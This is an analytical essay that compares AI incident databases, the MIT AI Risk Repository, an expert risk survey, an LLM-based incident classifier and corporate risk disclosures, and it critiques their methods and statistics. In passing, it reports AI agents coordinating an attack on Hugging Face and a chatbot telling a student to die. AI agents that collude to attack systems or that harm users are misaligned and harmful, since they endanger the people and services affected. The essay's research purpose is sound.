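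| Records per individual case | 8 | About 26 | About threefold |

The number of records per case roughly tripled between the two years, so the raw count greatly exaggerated the increase, whereas steady duplication would have left the trend intact. With only four cases in total, the threefold increase is not reliable either.

Stories about general trends are common in the monitor. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) records that the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%, and its summary mentions no particular victim. A July record labelled as an incident covers a "global surge" in AI-driven fraud, including $893 million of losses in the US. That record adds one to the total, the same as the record of a man in Bengaluru who was fined 500 rupees after a traffic camera mistook the guitar on his back for a passenger without a helmet.

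Even with this overcounting, Mengesha and colleagues are probably right to treat the databases as a lower bound for self-harm, since usage figures suggest that far more harmful conversations occur than any database records. That conclusion depends on the usage figures, though, and the 77 records identify only three cases.

### Automated and human-edited collection

The same researchers also looked for matching incidents in the AI Incident Database, where a language model found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both of the 2024 incidents and six of the 2025 incidents were individual cases, and the rest were safety tests and general stories. For 2025, the human-edited database had less than a sixth as many matching records as the monitor but twice as many individual cases, although its six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as physical self-harm.

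| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Size in spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Sources | News articles | News, court filings, academic papers, social media and official notices |
| Speed | Usually within days | From days to years after the event |
| Later developments | Often a new record | Usually added to the existing incident |
| Languages | Daily news from many countries | Depends on contributors and the editor's searches |
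| Access to the data | Up to 100 results per download | Complete download |

The monitor's clearest advantages are speed and geographical range. The first ten records on its November 10 list came from nine countries, including Serbia, Türkiye and Bulgaria. The AI Incident Database's two incident editors could not cover that many countries every day, but they can search one country's press in depth, as Atherton did for Kosovo, and go back to events that are no longer in the news.

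The monitor is therefore better for noticing that something has happened, and the AI Incident Database is better for counting separate cases.

### The common reporting framework of 2025

The OECD also wants people to report incidents directly and has designed a standard set of questions for these reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

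Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are optional.

OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* has an example that shows why naming the AI system is optional. A woman gave 830,000 euros to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. She could describe what happened and how much she lost, but she probably would not know which software made the videos, so she could not complete a form that required its name. Making the date optional is harder to justify, because most victims know roughly when they were harmed, and without a date it is difficult to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

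The question about the submitter is an improvement on news-based records. The answer shows whether the person works for the developer, uses the system, was affected by it or represents a regulator, so a reader can judge what the person was in a position to know. None of the 29 criteria covers whether anyone else has confirmed the account. The framework has no direct measure of exposure, only an optional question about how widely the system is deployed, with answers ranging from a pilot project to use across several countries.

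The severity scale has five levels, from lowest to highest: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The scale mixes how bad a harm is with whether it has happened, so a fault that could bring down an airliner, a serious hazard, ranks below the Bengaluru traffic fine, an incident.

Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the framework and planned to test it themselves by opening the monitor to public submissions. In December 2026, 21 months after publication, the OECD still described the submission process as "being developed", and there is little public sign that national authorities are using the framework. So far it appears to be used mainly in the monitor, where a language model fills in some of the fields from news articles.

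## The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland compile the AI Risk Repository from published documents that classify what could go wrong with AI, whereas the OECD's software can record a danger only once it has reached the news. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) explains how they find these documents, extract the risks and sort them with two taxonomies. An entry shows that someone has described a possible harm, not that the harm has occurred. MIT tracks harms that have occurred separately, in its AI Incident Tracker.

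### How the researchers compile the list

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven servers that host preprints, which are usually not peer reviewed. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". A document qualified only if it proposed its own classification of AI risks that applied across several industries and places. The team excluded documents that covered only one industry, one type of risk or one product, and those not in English. A short general list of risks could therefore qualify even though a detailed study of mistakes by medical AI would not, however strong its evidence.

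Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts using software that learned from their earlier choices and moved promising documents up the queue. Their conditions for stopping included seeing 50 irrelevant documents in a row. The software put one of four papers that the team already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue, so the team switched to a second model, which found the paper almost immediately. The researchers then followed up references and citations and asked the people who wrote the chosen documents what the search had missed. The repository's first version drew on 43 documents, which the team calls frameworks.

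The researchers copied each risk into a spreadsheet with its description and page number. They kept the original wording and did not judge whether the sources were right. Anyone can therefore check an entry against its source, but a risk from a peer-reviewed paper counts the same as one from an insurance company's report.

Most of the frameworks describe possible harms, but a few are based on real events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine new frameworks, including one based on 499 publicly reported incidents and a MITRE report based on 135 incidents involving chatbots. If the same harm appears in the repository and in an incident database, both entries may be based on the same event.

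### The causal taxonomy and the seven domains

The causal taxonomy has three parts. "Entity" is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the harm. "Intent" separates the expected results of pursuing a goal from the unexpected ones. "Timing" separates risks that occur before deployment from those that occur afterwards. Each part also has an "Other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit both categories.

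The team developed this taxonomy by revising one from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy over three rounds, until it fitted the entries. They built the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, in the same way, starting from a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. That classification had six areas. Many entries about safety failures, security weaknesses and competition between developers did not fit these, and the team ended up with seven domains. The table shows how often each domain appeared when the repository had 65 frameworks.

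| Domain | Share of entries | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| 3. Misinformation | 4% | 46% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 76% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |

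The domain for malicious actors has three subdomains:

- **Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale** covers propaganda, automated censorship and mass monitoring that aim to manipulate politics, opinion or behavior.
- **Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm** covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. One of the paper's examples is a small pharmaceutical company whose software generated 40,000 possible nerve agents in under six hours.
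- **Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation** covers using AI to gain an advantage over somebody else, for example by impersonating a person the victim trusts. It also includes blackmail, humiliating sexual images and plagiarism, so a student's machine-written essay shares a category with a $15,000 phone scam.

When combining data from different versions, it is safer to match these subdomains by name than by number. Slattery and colleagues number cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but the numbers are swapped on the project's main web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Matching by number could therefore misclassify fraud as cyberattacks.

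Voice-clone fraud is easy to code. In two of the frameworks, Weidinger and colleagues warn that a scammer could train a model on someone's speech or writing, pose as that person and ask for money. The entity is human because the scammer decides to do it. The risk is intentional because the scammer expects the result, and the timing is post-deployment because the risk arises after the software is released. In the domain taxonomy, it belongs under fraud.

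The wording of a source can change how a risk is coded. If a framework listed "AI systems that impersonate relatives", a coder following the text closely might enter AI as the entity, although the crime would be the same. Disinformation made with AI could fit under either misinformation or malicious actors, and the coder must pick the more relevant one. One person codes each entry and raises difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks the same way.

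### From 777 risks to 1,725

The repository has grown with every version.

| Version | Date | Frameworks | Risks | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

Version 3 added the subdomain "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with each other. Some of the project's pages are out of date. The announcement of Version 4, for instance, gives the new total of over 1,700 risks near the top and the old total of over 1,600 further down. It also reports about 200 new entries, although the published totals rose by only 113.

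Version 4 still appears to be the latest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its work lists an April 2026 update to a different project but no later version of the repository. The team had hoped to publish an update every quarter in 2025 but published only two. One reason may be a shortage of suitable material. The team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents between May 2024 and March 2025, but only nine of 78 over the rest of 2025.

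The number of risks depends heavily on how finely each framework divides them. The original 43 frameworks supplied about 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 supplied about 67 each, or roughly 600 in total. The size of the first version is also uncertain, because *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compared the repository with risks reported by developers, counted 967 risks in the original frameworks rather than the repository's 777. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many different ways AI could cause harm, and its growth does not mean that AI has become more dangerous.

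### What the percentages mean

In the first version, 51% of the entries attributed the risk to an AI system and 34% to humans. These percentages only describe the wording of the lists in 43 documents, so they don't show that AI itself is more dangerous than the people using it.

In Version 4, the figures were 42% for AI and 38% for humans. If they cover all the entries and the team did not recode the old ones, only about 35% of the entries added since 2024 attribute the risk to AI, and about 41% attribute it to humans. The newer frameworks would then attribute more risks to humans than to AI, the reverse of the original ones. The choice of documents alone could explain this difference, without any change in AI.

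The ranking of risks can also depend on whether entries or frameworks are counted. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of entries and appears in 33% of frameworks. Cyberattacks and weapons account for 5% of entries but appear in 57% of frameworks. A framework that lists hate speech, violent content and pornography separately adds three entries about toxic content but is counted as one framework.

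Repeated entries for the same risk are also not independent evidence. The first version included three frameworks that Weidinger and colleagues published in successive years, and several other research groups appeared more than once. When the 2021 and 2022 frameworks both include impersonation, the repository has two entries that probably reflect the same line of thought. Authors also borrow from one another's lists, and Slattery and colleagues selected Weidinger's partly because it was widely cited.

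The press and the researchers have both sometimes read more into the repository than it contains. ITPro's headline, *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, implies that somebody had measured the risks, but the repository has no information on likelihood or severity, as Slattery and colleagues clearly state. Yet they also suggest that regulators could address the human share of the risks with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards. Those shares reflect how 74 documents phrased the risks, so they are a poor basis for dividing a regulator's budget.

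The percentages are more useful for finding gaps. The average framework mentions eight of the 24 subdomains and none mentions more than 20, so a company that relied on a single framework would probably overlook most subdomains. Only 7% of frameworks mention multi-agent risks, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. These figures are low because few authors have written about the subjects, and the risks could still be large.

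### Asking 272 experts which risks matter most

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are the most serious. The core researchers had all worked on the repository, and they took its 24 subdomains as the list of risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

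For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

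These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from one to five. The last column gives each risk's share of the repository's entries as of spring 2025.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic measures | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 1% |
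| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 4% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 3% |

The number of entries for a risk in the repository is evidently a poor guide to how serious experts consider it. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, has among the fewest entries, but experts in the survey rated it among the most severe risks. Lack of capability or robustness is the most common risk, at 9% of entries, but was not among the five that experts rated most severe.

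The order within the top five means very little, because the average severities differ by only 0.05 points. Two of the five also overlap. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from an accident or from an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

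Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic measures, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The experts also judged who was vulnerable to each risk and who should address it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible. They rated information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors. Saeri and colleagues compare AI to aviation and medicine, where the public also depends on manufacturers and regulators for its safety, but argue that AI mostly lacks the standards and liability rules that hold those industries accountable.

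### How far to trust the estimates

The percentages for catastrophe are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Participants also rated only their own specialties, which may be the risks that worry them most. Estimates from forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they are hard to compare with the survey because the tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, around 800 million deaths.

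The format of the question may also have raised the estimates. An expert who had no idea what would happen and divided the 100 points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%, nearly as much as the highest-rated risk received. People asked to divide points among several boxes also tend to put a few in each, which could help explain why no risk fell below 5%. Because the published figures are averages, a minority of experts can have a large effect on them. If one expert in ten answered 50% and the rest answered zero, the average would be 5%.

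Another difficulty is that "catastrophe" covers both a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, which most people would consider far worse. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. Some experts may also have added up smaller losses instead of imagining a single disaster, in which case losses of $20 billion a year for five years would count as a catastrophe.

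The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. According to Saeri and colleagues, they disagreed more about risks with no past cases to base an estimate on, such as misaligned AI or power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime. More evidence could settle some of the disagreements about who is vulnerable, but it would help less with disagreements about responsibility. Whether a cloud provider should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, for example, is partly a moral question.

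Participants agreed little when each could pick three top concerns from the full list. Only 26.8% of the experts chose the top-ranked risk, cyberattacks and weapons, while random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this question but 20th by severity, so people who specialise in a risk may see it quite differently from the wider panel.

Despite these problems, the study gives a rough idea of which risks informed people consider severe and why, which neither the repository nor an incident database does. It also covers harms with no track record. I'm cautious about any single percentage, but the broad pattern is more believable, particularly the high ratings for cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

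### Should a list include harms that have not happened?

The best argument for listing harms in advance is that incident records provide very little evidence about rare catastrophes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, close to the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, there would still be about a 74% chance of six years passing without one. The AI Incident Database has been public for about six years, so the lack of such a catastrophe in its records is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. The evidence is weaker still if the danger is growing, because the early years would then be a poor guide to the later ones.

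A list can also prompt people to test for a problem before it harms anybody. The repository's team added multi-agent risks in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. A company that used the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues recommend, would have had a reason to examine how its agents behaved in groups. One match does not prove that the list is good at prediction, because some of its more than 1,600 risks are bound to come true.

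The main objection to the repository is that its published method has detailed rules for adding risks but none for removing them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) mentioned removing categories only as a possible part of a "stretch goal" for 2025, and the team has since added one subdomain and apparently removed none. A risk can therefore stay on the list after engineers have solved it or researchers have refuted the original argument for it.

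How much this matters depends on what the list is for. A record of what people have published should keep entries that turn out to be mistaken, but each item on a checklist takes up time that a safety team could spend on something else. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as both a record and a checklist.

The Delphi study cannot serve as the missing test. None of the 24 risks was given less than a 5% chance of catastrophe, so a rule that removed risks below that threshold would remove nothing. Low ratings can also mislead, as with the risk to the welfare of AI systems. The survey's scale covered only harm to humans and their institutions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the low ratings that this risk is unimportant.

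It would be better to keep every entry and add a status to each. The team could record whether the harm has happened, what conditions it would require, and what evidence would justify retiring it from the checklist. They would mark voice-clone fraud as having occurred. They could retire a risk that depended on a particular security flaw once developers had fixed the flaw. Some of the broadest risks, such as "governance failure", might never have a clear test, but users of the checklist would at least know that.

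Unlike the repository's entries, the experts' forecasts have a deadline, September 2030. Their estimates imply that, on average, at least about 2.5 of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by then under business as usual, and at least 1.5 with pragmatic measures. These averages hold even if the risks are closely linked, although close links would make it more likely that several catastrophes happen together or that none happens. If none has happened by the deadline, that would be a good reason to lower the estimates, though it would not prove the panel wrong.

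## Matching recorded incidents to listed risks

The experts' forecasts run until 2030, but researchers can already compare the repository's list of risks with past incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts recorded incidents into the repository's 24 subdomains, so readers can see which listed risks have many incidents and which have almost none. Two other research teams have used MIT's categories to compare incidents with the risks that AI developers and public companies had warned about.

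### How the AI Incident Tracker works

Simon Mylius built the tracker while a fellow at GovAI. The company Arcola AI now runs the software, which has classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes software that sends a language model two requests for each incident. In the first, the model reads all the attached reports, summarises the event, lists the harms and assigns labels from MIT's domain and causal taxonomies. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The software stores a short justification for each label, which readers can check if they disagree. It also gives each incident one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels: unacceptable (which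 the Act bans), high, limited or minimal.

The severity scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the model applies it separately to each type of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 types. Ten come from the harm taxonomy of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and include physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" covers both small harms and incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a count of negligible ratings does not separate the two. Mylius cautions that the levels are not equivalent across types, so a 4 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

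### Classifying a deepfake investment scam

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1236* (2025) covers a network of scammers who used deepfake videos of celebrities and politicians to promote fake trading platforms, including one called Quantum AI. The record has 28 reports, including a BBC story about a kitchen fitter from Brighton who lost £75,000 after seeing a fake advertisement featuring the financial journalist Martin Lewis.

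The model put the incident in the domain for malicious actors and the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The subdomain for false or misleading information would have been wrong, because it covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently. The labels for timing (post-deployment) and intent (intentional) are the same as for voice-clone fraud.

The harm is labelled as caused by "AI", which is hard to defend. People ran this scam, and the definitions in *MIT*, the AI Incident Database's page about the taxonomy, attribute improper use of AI to humans. Figures on the same page suggest that the problem is common. In an earlier set of 988 classified incidents, 416 were intentional, but only 281 were attributed to humans and eight to "other", so at least 127 were both intentional and attributed to AI. Some of these labels may be right, because the taxonomy allows for an AI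 system that somebody designed to deceive. But the split of 699 incidents for AI and 281 for humans probably understates the role of people.

Part of the difficulty is that the tracker classifies incidents with a taxonomy that researchers designed for risks, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. A list of risks can usefully separate dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. But incidents nearly always involve a system in use, and 958 of the 988 had the label "post-deployment", so an analyst learns very little from that label.

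The model has to choose a severity level for each of the 13 types of harm, from the investors' financial losses to environmental damage, which should be negligible here. Each incident gets one set of ratings, whether it is a network that has operated since about 2020 or a phone call to one victim. In spot-checks in 2025, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

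The EU risk level is probably the hardest label to choose. The AI Act requires only transparency for most deepfakes, which suggests "limited". But it also bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, which suggests "unacceptable".

### Two experts, ten incidents and eight models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of how well the models classify incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the attached reports and the instructions that the models receive. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The two classifiers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each rating. The researchers compared these labels with the output of eight models, including Claude Sonnet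 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

For severity and EU risk level, where the categories have an order, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D<sub>observed</sub> / D<sub>chance</sub>

D<sub>observed</sub> is the average squared distance between two raters' answers. Ratings of 2 and 3 have a squared distance of 1, while ratings of 1 and 4 have a squared distance of 9. D<sub>chance</sub> is the average expected if the raters had used each level as often as they actually did but assigned the levels to incidents at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

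Kappa between the two experts was only 0.31 for severity, across 100 ratings, and 0.56 for EU risk level, across ten. By the usual rule of thumb, that is "fair" agreement on severity and "moderate" agreement on risk level. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to incomplete reports and partly to categories that require judgment. Matching the experts on severity is therefore a low standard for a model.

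With the original prompt, several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, domain and causal labels. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the baseline missed it by about one incident. Four models had a negative kappa on EU risk level: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their EU ratings, especially those that differed from the experts' consensus, and to suggest clarifications to the prompt. It suggested five, which the researchers tested separately and together on the same ten incidents. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

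The final result is weak evidence that the new prompt would work on other incidents, because Opus 4.6 had in effect seen where the answers were wrong before the retest, and the researchers chose the best of several prompts. They plan to set aside other human-reviewed incidents to test the tracker.

The comparison with the human baseline also favours the models, because the researchers compared the experts with each other but compared each model with the experts' consensus. Suppose two experts each label 80% of incidents correctly, make mistakes independently, and always settle on the right label after discussion. They would agree on only about two-thirds of incidents before the discussion, so a model that was right 70% of the time would beat this baseline even though both experts were more accurate.

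### What ten incidents can show

With only ten incidents, most of the scores are very imprecise. For the domain, subdomain and EU labels, one incident changes the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. If a model matched the consensus on eight of the ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be about 44% to 97%. Each incident had one subdomain, so the sample covered at most ten of the 24 subdomains and left at least 14 untested. The pilot rated only ten types of harm, so it provides no evidence about the three that the tracker's team added.

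The pilot still helped find a serious fault. Four models from three companies did worse than chance on the same task, so the instructions were probably the cause, and the researchers could start fixing them without waiting for a larger study. But the sample was too small to rank the better models or estimate how many of the tracker's 1,600 records have wrong labels.

The tracker's EU risk-level figures warrant particular caution. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* classes 26% of incidents as high risk and 5% as unacceptable risk, while an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository site gave 35% and 3%. New incidents, a different model or a different prompt could each have contributed to the change.

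Language models may do better with narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with human raters about which incidents matched a specific question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 between the model and the humans and 0.56 among the humans. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. They describe this as a sanity check with too few raters per topic to establish whether the model was as good as a person.

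### What developers warn about in model cards

The *AI Model Risk Catalog* compared recorded incidents with the risks developers list in model cards, the pages that describe AI models on Hugging Face. Its researchers downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the section contained only the template's request for information. The researchers used GPT-4o and manual checks to remove duplicates, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

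They sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into MIT's seven domains, then compared each domain's share of the risks and of the incidents with its share in the repository's first version. The table shows five of the domains.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks (MIT repository) | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
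| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents but at most 4% of the developers' risks, since 4% was the share for all kinds of misuse. Developers wrote much more about bias and toxic content (44% of their risks, against 27% of incidents) and system failures (37% against 24%). A developer can measure a model's errors before releasing it but has no such test for how strangers will use it. Some developers may also be reluctant to say that a voice model would be useful for fraud.

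*The AI Model Risk Catalog* concludes that researchers neglected fraud and manipulation too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Misuse made up 17% of the risks researchers listed and 22% of incidents, and part of this gap could come from the labelling, because people labelled the repository's risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. In a test on 967 of the repository's risks, GPT-4o wrongly put 32 under malicious actors, more than under any other domain. Those errors would raise the misuse share by about three percentage points, minus any misuse risks that it put elsewhere. If GPT-4o made similar mistakes with incidents, the real gap could be quite small.

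The shares also measure different things. A researcher needs to list voice-clone fraud only once, however many people it harms. In a later version of the repository, 71% of the frameworks mention misuse, so researchers evidently had not generally overlooked it. The developers' percentages are based on all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, so if 1,000 developers had pasted the same warning into their cards, it would have counted 1,000 times.

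Another set of incidents could have suggested a different blind spot. *RiskNet* (2026) sorts incidents from the news into the same subdomains, with 18% under cyberattacks and weapons and 12% under fraud. An earlier version of MIT's tracker showed very few cyberattacks among misuse incidents in the AI Incident Database. A researcher who relied on *RiskNet* might have concluded that developers were neglecting cyberattacks more than fraud.

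### What companies tell investors

US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these disclosures covered the harms that later occurred. The study used 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the public database AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned both the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings to MIT's 24 subdomains.

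For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event by a company that provided or used the AI system. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it disclosed it in its next filing.

| | In the next filing | Not in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

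The companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for half of the incidents. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its filings of the type of harm that occurred in November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

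The share missed varied by type of harm, from 33% for system failures and 42% for fraud to 97% for disinformation and surveillance and 100% for damage to the information ecosystem, which includes the Turkish case. Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone whose car crashes can sue the manufacturer, but a less informed public has no obvious claim against anyone. Scams fall in between, because the victims bear most of the loss and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

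The researchers checked whether companies that disclose many risks would produce this pattern by chance. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed an average of 29% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the real data, so chance is a poor explanation.

Companies now disclose more risks. Their filings missed 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. Their own incidents do not seem to have been the main reason, since a company that began disclosing a risk had had a similar incident of its own in the previous year only 6% of the time. Many companies added warnings about AI at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

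### The limits of the comparison with investors' filings

Matching by risk type is lenient towards companies because even a very general warning can count as a match. For example, the researchers matched a case of Microsoft's Bing chatbot inventing information to a warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Nearly half of the matches in a sample relied on such general sentences, so under a stricter test more than half of the incidents would have had no match.

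The study also excludes most misuse incidents. Misuse accounted for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match, partly because 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents had no identified company. If a phone scam uses unknown voice-cloning software, for example, nobody knows which company's filings to check, so the scam cannot count as missed or disclosed. The 8% is about 150 incidents, of which 64 concern disinformation and surveillance, so the 42% figure for fraud comes from fewer than 100 cases. Many of these involve a known platform, such as Facebook running deepfake advertisements, and they may not be typical of AI-enabled fraud.

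The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they did not file with the SEC, although OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Five companies accounted for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results are mostly about large, well-known firms.

A missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law. One misleading image in Google's search results may be too minor to affect Alphabet's investors. Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on what the incidents cost, so they could not tell whether a company had hidden an expense or had none to disclose.

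The labels were tested more than the tracker's. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 agreed with a human coder with a kappa of 0.92. But that check used only one human coder, and the MIT pilot shows how much two experts can differ.

### Why a listed risk may have no matching incident

A listed risk may have no recorded incidents because the harm has not happened yet. This is the most natural explanation when the harm is a disaster nobody could overlook, such as an attack that kills thousands of people with a chemical weapon designed by AI. Reporters would have covered such an attack and the databases would include it, so the absence of a record is good evidence that it has not happened, though not that it is unlikely to happen.

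For other harms, the absence of records means very little. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 19% of the MIT AI Risk Repository's entries, but an earlier version of its site reported at most three incidents in that domain in any year. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* lists only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Data centers use electricity every day, so newspapers have no single event with a date and a victim to report. The tracker's severity scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Electricity statistics and employment surveys would be better places to look for these harms.

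Some harms have a date and a victim but never reach a database. A person who loses money to a voice-cloning scam may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. More searching can reveal whether incidents are going unrecorded, as it did when Atherton found 15 in Kosovo's press. If a careful search of police reports and bank records still found nothing, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the harm was rare.

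A third possibility is that the category is too vague to match anything. One developer's model card warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". That could refer to a romance scam, a political deepfake or an ordinary film, so no incident could clearly confirm or refute it. Broad categories can also create false matches. Using the same company disclosures, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents missed fell from 50% to 42% when they matched by the seven domains instead of the 24 subdomains, and to 26% when they accepted any warning about harm from AI.

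### Incidents that fit no category

Some recorded incidents involve risks that nobody has listed. The tracker is badly suited to finding these incidents, because the MIT pilot required each model to choose one category from each taxonomy. A model therefore had to put any new kind of incident in the nearest category, where it would look like another example of a familiar risk.

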